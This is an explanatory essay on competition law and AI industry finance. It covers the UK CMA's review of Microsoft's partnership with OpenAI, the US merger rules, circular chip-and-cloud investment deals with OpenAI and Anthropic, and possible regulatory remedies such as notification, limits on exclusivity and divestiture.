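The CMA concluded that Microsoft had a "high degree of material influence" over OpenAI's policy but could not determine it. The CMA acknowledged that there is no sharp boundary between influencing a company's policy and determining it, but its conclusion fits the evidence for early 2025. If Microsoft had controlled OpenAI, it probably would not have let OpenAI sell a rival product to Microsoft's customers or raise billions to reduce its dependence on Microsoft.

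The CMA did not decide whether Microsoft had de facto control of OpenAI in 2023 or 2024 and then lost it. It asked whether Microsoft "currently" controlled OpenAI, and relied particularly on recent changes to the compute contract.

### Why nobody reviewed the influence Microsoft already had

Microsoft announced its first investment in OpenAI in 2019, so the four-month deadline passed long before ChatGPT existed. The CMA did not think the investment worth investigating at the time, because AI was at an early stage and OpenAI was not selling anything in the UK. When Microsoft invested a further $10 billion in January 2023, it sent the CMA a briefing note. The CMA again decided not to investigate, reasoning that Microsoft had probably had material influence over OpenAI since 2019 and that the new agreements had not changed this.

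The law has a serious gap. An investor can acquire material influence while a developer is too small to review, wait four months, and then increase that influence substantially without triggering a new review, as long as it stops short of de facto control. OpenAI went from having no commercial business in Britain to being a leading AI company during that period. Restarting the four-month period when influence rises substantially would close the gap, but companies would find it harder to know when a deal was safe from review.

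The CMA also said its decision did not mean that the partnership raised no competition concerns. The law firm Macfarlanes notes in *Open and shut?* that, without jurisdiction, the CMA had no basis for exploring whether Microsoft might shut rivals out. News reports that Microsoft had been "cleared" were therefore wrong if they meant that the CMA had examined the partnership's effects and found them harmless.

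### The American test is different

Section 7 of the Clayton Act, the main US merger statute, can apply to an investment even if it gives the investor no control. It forbids a company to acquire "the whole or any part of the stock" of another if the deal may substantially lessen competition. It exempts shares bought solely for investment, as long as the buyer does not use them to reduce competition.

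The arrangement in the Supreme Court case *United States v. du Pont* (1957) closely resembles today's deals. The chemical company du Pont had bought 23% of General Motors by 1919 and sold it large quantities of car paint and fabric. The government sued in 1949, and the Court held that the stake violated section 7 because it had helped du Pont win General Motors' business at the expense of other suppliers. Du Pont was liable even though it held only a minority stake and had bought it about 30 years before the suit.

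The parallel has limits. Du Pont's shares carried votes, and General Motors bought a large part of the paint and fabric used in American cars. To win a similar case against a cloud provider, the FTC would have to define the market for AI computing, show that the developer's orders made up a substantial part of it, and link those orders to the investment. Its staff did none of this in the 2025 study.

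The rules on notifying deals in advance are much narrower than section 7. They cover purchases of voting securities, which are shares that already let the holder vote for directors. Non-voting shares require no filing. Under the terms the CMA described, Amazon's and Google's notes convert into non-voting shares, so they would require no filing even on conversion. The agencies can still challenge a deal that needed no filing, but they may have to learn its terms another way, as the FTC did with its study.

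The EU and Germany did not review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI as a merger either. EU merger law requires "decisive influence", a higher threshold than Britain's, and Fortune (2024) reported that EU regulators saw no need for a formal investigation because the partnership fell short of a takeover. Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, applies a lower threshold, closer to Britain's. In November 2023 it concluded that Microsoft had probably met that threshold in 2019, but that the partnership could not be reviewed because OpenAI had no substantial business in Germany at the time.

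### Did the companies design the deals to avoid review?

Campaign groups argue that the companies structured their deals to avoid merger review, and the CMA's decisions provide some support for this. Amazon and Google both bought non-voting stakes, which kept the deals out of the American filing system and made influence harder to prove in Britain. Google's consultation rights were in a side letter first signed in October 2022, and the CMA learned of them only in April 2024, while it was looking into Amazon. Microsoft gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board and loosened its exclusivity during the CMA's investigation, and the law firm Macfarlanes suggests that some changes to the partnership may have been a response to the investigation.

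All of these choices have other explanations. Founders often try to keep votes away from large investors, and OpenAI needed more computers than Microsoft was supplying. Microsoft responded to the Mistral decision by saying that "investment and partnership are essential to new players in the AI economy" (quoted in Neowin's *Microsoft's partnership with AI startup Mistral avoids probe by UK's CMA*). This is a fair argument for allowing the deals, but not for exempting them from review, because a regulator can examine an investment and then approve it.

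Clever drafting did not decide most of the British cases either. Amazon's deal avoided UK merger control because Anthropic's UK sales were small, and Microsoft's did because the CMA had let the 2019 investment pass. An unusual structure does not always keep a deal out of the CMA's reach. When Microsoft hired much of the staff of the AI startup Inflection in 2024 and licensed its technology, the CMA found that it had jurisdiction, according to Linklaters' *Twenty-fourth Platypus Post*, and then cleared the deal. The campaigners have a stronger argument about the American filing rules, under which the form of the investment determined whether the agencies were told about it in advance.

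In 2026 the UK government consulted on narrowing the CMA's tests for material influence and de facto control to a closed list of factors, according to A&O Shearman's *UK antitrust regime set for further reform as government pushes growth agenda*. A closed list would address the complaint that the tests are vague, but if it left out supply contracts, it would end the principle from the Mistral case. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Pushing ahead* reports that the government confirmed its general plans for a Competition Reform Bill in that year's King's Speech, before responding to the consultation.

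### Regulating cloud companies without a merger

The CMA can also act against a powerful company that has made no acquisition. A 2024 law lets it give a company "strategic market status" in a digital activity where the company has entrenched power, and then set rules for its conduct. In July 2025 the CMA's *Cloud services market investigation* ended with a recommendation to prioritise investigating whether Microsoft and AWS should have this status.

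On 31 March 2026 the CMA's board decided not to pursue strategic market status (SMS) investigations into cloud services for the time being, which Macfarlanes' *CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations raises questions* called "a surprise move". The CMA accepted promises from Microsoft and Amazon on egress fees and on making their services work better with other clouds. Tech Policy Press' *UK Cloud Regulator Opts for Voluntary Commitments* describes these promises as non-binding. Lower egress fees would make it cheaper for an AI developer to move its data, but would not release it from a commitment to spend billions with its investor.

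The board chose instead to investigate Microsoft's business software, partly over concerns that its licensing terms restrict competition between cloud providers, according to Computer Weekly's *CMA to launch strategic market status investigation into Microsoft*. In October the CMA proposed giving Microsoft strategic market status in that business (*Proposed decision*, 2026). The final decision is due by 13 February 2027. The CMA has listed cloud licensing and AI features among the subjects for possible further work, according to EconoTimes's *CMA Publishes Microsoft Software Review Responses Ahead of 2027 Decision* (2026).

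## Do the later circular deals change the case for intervention?

The partnerships that the FTC and the CMA studied look small compared with later deals. In September 2025 Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, announced a plan to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, which would equip its data centres with Nvidia's products. The plan became the standard example of a circular deal, although Nvidia never carried it out in that form.

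### How $100 billion became $30 billion

NVIDIA (2025) and OpenAI (2025) announced the same terms on 22 September. OpenAI would install at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems, measured by the power they draw, and Nvidia would invest "progressively as each gigawatt is deployed", an average of $10 billion per gigawatt. The companies had signed only a letter of intent, which bound neither to the investment. According to Fierce Network's *OpenAI and NVIDIA partner to deploy 10 gigawatts of NVIDIA systems*, Nvidia would be a "preferred" partner, so OpenAI could still buy other companies' chips.

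Nvidia warned in its next quarterly filing that there was "no assurance" of a final agreement, according to Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026). In December its finance chief, Colette Kress, said its $500 billion forecast of data-centre bookings excluded the plan. On 27 February 2026 OpenAI instead announced a $110 billion funding round, with $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from Nvidia and SoftBank. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told an investor conference the following week that the original $100 billion was "probably not in the cards", partly because OpenAI was preparing to go public. Altman called reports of a rift "insanity" and said OpenAI would remain a "gigantic customer".

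The change in terms mattered more for competition than the smaller sum. Under the letter of intent, OpenAI would have received money only as it installed Nvidia's systems, not a competitor's. The $30 billion investment did not have that condition. But OpenAI committed to Nvidia capacity at the same time, and the companies have not said whether the investment depended on that commitment.

### What a chip maker gains from owning part of a customer

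Microsoft, Amazon and Google all build models that compete with those of the developers they fund. Nvidia mainly sells chips to nearly everyone, so it has reason to want many AI developers, especially ones that, unlike Google, do not design their own chips. An investment that helps such a developer survive can both protect Nvidia's market and increase competition between AI models.

When chips are scarce, Nvidia could also serve the developers it partly owns before their rivals, but its stake in OpenAI gives it little reason to. OpenAI's funding round closed at a valuation of $852 billion, at which $30 billion buys about 3.5% of the company and even $100 billion would have bought only about 12%. If Nvidia earns a 70% margin and loses a $100 million sale by turning away one of OpenAI's rivals, OpenAI would have to earn another $2 billion in profit for Nvidia's share to make up the loss. In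 a shortage, Nvidia, like a cloud provider, loses almost nothing by refusing an order, but it still collects only three or four cents of each extra dollar that OpenAI earns.

Nvidia has a much stronger interest in discouraging its customers from buying rival chips, because it earns the whole margin when they buy from Nvidia instead. Funding that arrives only when a customer installs Nvidia's systems could discourage them, since a competing chip maker would have to match both the chips and the funding.

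Within two weeks of Nvidia's announcement, its main competitor, AMD, made its own deal with OpenAI, giving the customer shares instead of buying them. In October 2025 OpenAI agreed to install six gigawatts of AMD chips, and AMD gave it warrants to buy up to 160 million AMD shares for a cent each, in stages that depended on the purchases and on AMD's share price. Nvidia's plan therefore did not stop AMD from selling to OpenAI. A chip start-up without valuable shares to offer could not have made the same deal, however good its chips were.

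When the plan became public, Nvidia told Reuters that it would treat every customer as a top priority, whether or not it held a stake in them. Outsiders cannot check this because they do not see Nvidia's order queue.

### The deals in late 2026

After OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27% of the company. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on new computing capacity but at that point kept its exclusivity over the API. The next month, Microsoft and Nvidia also pledged money to OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, which promised to spend $30 billion on Azure, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview*.

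Anthropic's contracts became much easier to study when it went public in November 2026. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) and *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) give the main figures from its final prospectus. OpenAI has published no such document. *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (AIStockWire, 2026), a tally of signed compute contracts, puts Amazon's total from the two developers at $248 billion. Subtracting Anthropic's minimum leaves about $138 billion from OpenAI.

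| Investor | Developer | Investment | Purchase commitment | Exclusivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | OpenAI | $30 billion | Nvidia capacity, value not reported | None reported |
| Microsoft | OpenAI | About 27% stake | $250 billion | API only, as of October 2025 |
| Amazon | OpenAI | $50 billion | About $138 billion | None over compute |
| AMD | OpenAI | None; OpenAI receives AMD warrants | Six gigawatts of chips | None |
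| Amazon | Anthropic | 14.6% stake | At least $110 billion by April 2036 | None; AWS is primary |
| Google | Anthropic | 13.4% stake | At least $121.3 billion by July 2033 | None |
| Microsoft | Anthropic | Up to $5 billion pledged in 2025; $1 billion of shares bought in 2026 | At least $47.2 billion by June 2033 | None |
| Nvidia | Anthropic | $10 billion of shares bought in 2026 | Indirect, through cloud companies | None |

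FTC staff could not tell whether a developer could take an investor's money without buying the investor's compute. Anthropic now cannot do so for part of its funding. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Amazon will provide up to $15 billion more, in $5 billion steps, as Anthropic reaches computing-capacity milestones under their commercial agreements. AMD agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's shares as its chips arrived and went into service, although it paid half of that early, at the share offering.

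Broadcom's financing is the most literally circular. Anthropic leases computing equipment from Broadcom for about $125.2 billion over five years, and it can cover up to $42 billion of the rent by issuing notes to Broadcom, normally at 9% interest. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found a clause that bars Anthropic from ever drawing this money in cash, so it can use the loan only for Broadcom's equipment. Sellers of expensive machinery often lend to their customers this way, and the clause does not stop Anthropic from using its other money to rent equipment elsewhere.

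### Several suppliers, less control

Anthropic now buys from so many companies that no single investor seems able to dictate its plans. It sells its models on all three big clouds, according to a funding announcement published by its investor GIC. The suppliers' shares carry no general voting rights. Under the structure described in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the founders hold 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, and an independent trust elects most of the board.

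Anthropic also depends less on its suppliers for money than it did in 2023, when Amazon and Google supplied most of the large sums that kept it growing. Its public offering raised $91.6 billion before fees (Anthropic, 2026). Seven suppliers bought another $26 billion of shares alongside the offering, about 22% of the combined sum.

The contracts still leave the cloud providers with a good deal of influence. Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft minimum payments even if it does not use the capacity. It can terminate only for a serious breach by the supplier or, in Microsoft's case, for capacity that is never delivered. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) puts the minimums at an average of about $34 billion a year. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs in the third quarter of 2026 were running at about $39 billion a year, so the minimums would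 take up nearly nine-tenths of a budget that size. But those costs had grown 77% since the previous quarter. If that growth continues, Anthropic will soon need far more capacity than the minimums cover and can choose among suppliers for the rest. If costs level off, most of its compute spending will be committed to the three providers, which are also its investors.

Cloud providers have also become more important as sellers of Anthropic's models. Their marketplaces produced about 44% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, and Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the providers could see its prices and commercial terms. If Anthropic left a marketplace, it might lose customers as well as a chip supplier, whereas it could keep its customers if it lost only the supplier.

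Zinner (2026) fairly cautions in *Anthropic After the IPO* that these contractual rights do not show that a supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic. A prospectus would be unlikely to reveal whether the companies apply such pressure, in emails or otherwise.

### Who is left outside?

Spreading purchases across suppliers can reduce each supplier's control but still leave the largest companies financially tied to one another. Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia each have a financial interest in both OpenAI and Anthropic, so they gain less when one takes business from the other. Amazon's $50 billion would buy about 6% of OpenAI at its March 2026 valuation, compared with Amazon's 14.6% stake in Anthropic. These holdings are too small to make Amazon indifferent to which company wins, and its Anthropic shares carry no votes that it could use to weaken competition between the two.

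The long contracts may be a bigger threat to newcomers. AIStockWire attributes about 89% of the $1.57 trillion in signed contracts it counts to OpenAI and Anthropic. That figure exaggerates their share of all AI computing, because it leaves out the many data centres that Google, Amazon and Meta build for their own use and includes some contracts at their maximum value. Still, a start-up looking for a large block of chips in 2028 may find that the best capacity is already under contract.

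The large investors have not closed the market to other suppliers, because companies without a known stake in the developers have also won large orders. Oracle accounts for about $300 billion of the tally, all from OpenAI. Anthropic agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion with SpaceXAI, which owns the rival Grok models. Either side can cancel that deal on 90 days' notice after initial periods that end in early 2027. Anthropic has also committed about $11.6 billion to Akamai, a smaller cloud company.

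There is no comparable evidence about AI developers that have no supplier among their shareholders. Some of the best hints come from Anthropic, which warned that cloud providers might put their own needs first, or those of other customers, "including competitors in which they have invested". Lawyers write such warnings to cover anything that might go wrong, so the warning doesn't show that providers have done this. But Amazon and Google partly own Anthropic, so a start-up that neither has funded has more reason to worry about the risk than Anthropic does.

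In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) used public documents to chart relationships among about 9,700 organisations. Their map could eventually help to show whether the later circular deals change the case for intervention. They treat circular financing as a possible sign of market concentration, but note that some loops are a mark of a healthy industry. The map is incomplete because companies keep many deals private. It can show that two companies are connected, but a regulator would also need prices and delivery dates to see whether the connection disadvantages a third company.

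### What American authorities have done since January 2025

The FTC has been investigating Microsoft's cloud, software licensing and AI businesses since late 2024. Bloomberg reported in March 2025 that the inquiry had continued after Ferguson became the FTC's chair, and that it covered Microsoft's decision to cut funding for its own AI projects after its deal with OpenAI. That part of the inquiry would directly address one possible harm, the loss of a competitor that Microsoft might otherwise have built. In February 2026 Bloomberg reported that the FTC was also questioning Microsoft's rivals.

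Democratic senators Elizabeth Warren and Ron Wyden wrote to Google and Microsoft in April 2025 to ask about their partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI. Khan, who had opened the FTC's study, told Axios in November 2026 that the stakes in Anthropic created "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators.

The Justice Department has focused on Nvidia. It is examining whether Nvidia structured a $20 billion deal with the chip designer Groq to avoid merger review, according to Stanciuc's *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal* (2026). Nvidia took a non-exclusive licence to Groq's technology and hired its founder, but did not buy the company. A spokesperson called the deal "a prime example of the American system working as designed". The department is also examining whether Nvidia's planned $12.9 billion purchase of Hugging Face, a site where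 developers share AI models, would give Nvidia control over how models reach users.

These two inquiries concern a licence and an acquisition, not compute exchanged for equity, so a case against either deal would not establish that circular deals are unlawful. A broader investigation that began under President Biden is more relevant. It covers Nvidia's stakes in other companies and whether Nvidia pressured chip buyers, according to *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026). If Nvidia had threatened to delay a customer's chips for buying from AMD, the evidence would probably surface in that investigation.

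### Rules short of a break-up

If companies had to notify regulators when a supplier invests in a large customer, regulators would learn of these deals sooner. The American filing rules mostly don't cover non-voting shares, and Britain's four-month limit can expire before anyone understands a deal's importance. Public disclosure is too incomplete to replace notification. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's amended prospectus with its partners' 2026 filings and counted 18 relationships, only four of which both sides named. Companies also blacked out the prices, revenue targets and capacity milestones in the published contracts, the terms a regulator would most want to see.

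Extra filings could delay funding for start-ups that need it quickly, and most supplier investments are harmless. A high threshold would remove much of this objection. For example, notification could be required only when a supplier invests $1 billion or more and also signs a large supply contract with the same developer. Notification would not make any deal illegal, but of the proposals here it requires the least confidence that these deals cause harm, which nobody has yet measured.

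Limits on exclusivity would protect rival suppliers' access to the biggest customers. The Justice Department's search case against Google is a recent precedent. In September 2025, the court barred exclusive contracts for distributing Google's search engine and its Gemini app. Those contracts did not involve compute, though, and a company that builds a data centre for one customer has a better reason to want a guarantee. A ban on exclusivity might make it build less. It would also miss most of the deals in the table, which rely on minimum spending and milestones. A regulator worried about customer foreclosure would do better to limit how much of a developer's expected needs can be committed to one investor, and for how long.

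An equal-access duty would directly target input foreclosure by requiring cloud providers and chip makers to serve their partners' rivals on comparable terms. In a shortage, though, suppliers can't fill every order at once, so a regulator would need to decide whether a start-up's small order deserves the same treatment as a ten-year commitment. Forcing equal prices could also remove discounts that reflect real savings. A narrower rule that forbids suppliers to prioritize customers because of share ownership would avoid setting prices, but regulators would need to be able to inspect how suppliers prioritize orders.

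### Separation and divestiture

The law professors Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman have argued for equal-access duties and for separating layers of the AI industry. Under a full separation, a company could rent out compute or build AI models, but not both. A compute provider would then have no model business to favour and no use for a rival's confidential plans. But separation might weaken Google, which designs its chips and models together and is one of OpenAI's and Anthropic's strongest competitors. It would also do little about Nvidia's investments, because Nvidia is a chip maker. Internal barriers between staff who see customers' data and those who build competing models would address the misuse of confidential information with much less disruption, although outsiders would find them hard to police.

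Divestiture, a forced sale of the shares, has come closest to happening. In November 2024 the Justice Department proposed making Google sell its stake in Anthropic as part of the remedy in the search case. Anthropic objected that a forced sale would lower its value and make it harder to raise money, which would benefit larger competitors. In March 2025 the department withdrew the demand, citing the risk of unintended consequences for AI, and asked for advance notice of future investments instead. The court's remedies decision that September did not order a sale.

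Anthropic's objection was strong in 2025, when the company still relied on a few large backers. The objection is weaker for Anthropic now that the public has bought more than $90 billion of its shares, but it still applies to younger developers, because a cloud provider might not fund the next challenger if it expected to have to sell its stake.

A sale would also leave much of the relationship intact. Google could sell every share and still collect at least $121.3 billion under its cloud contract. Anthropic's non-voting shares generally gain a vote when an unrelated buyer acquires them, so a sale would give the new owners voting power that the supplier does not have with those shares.
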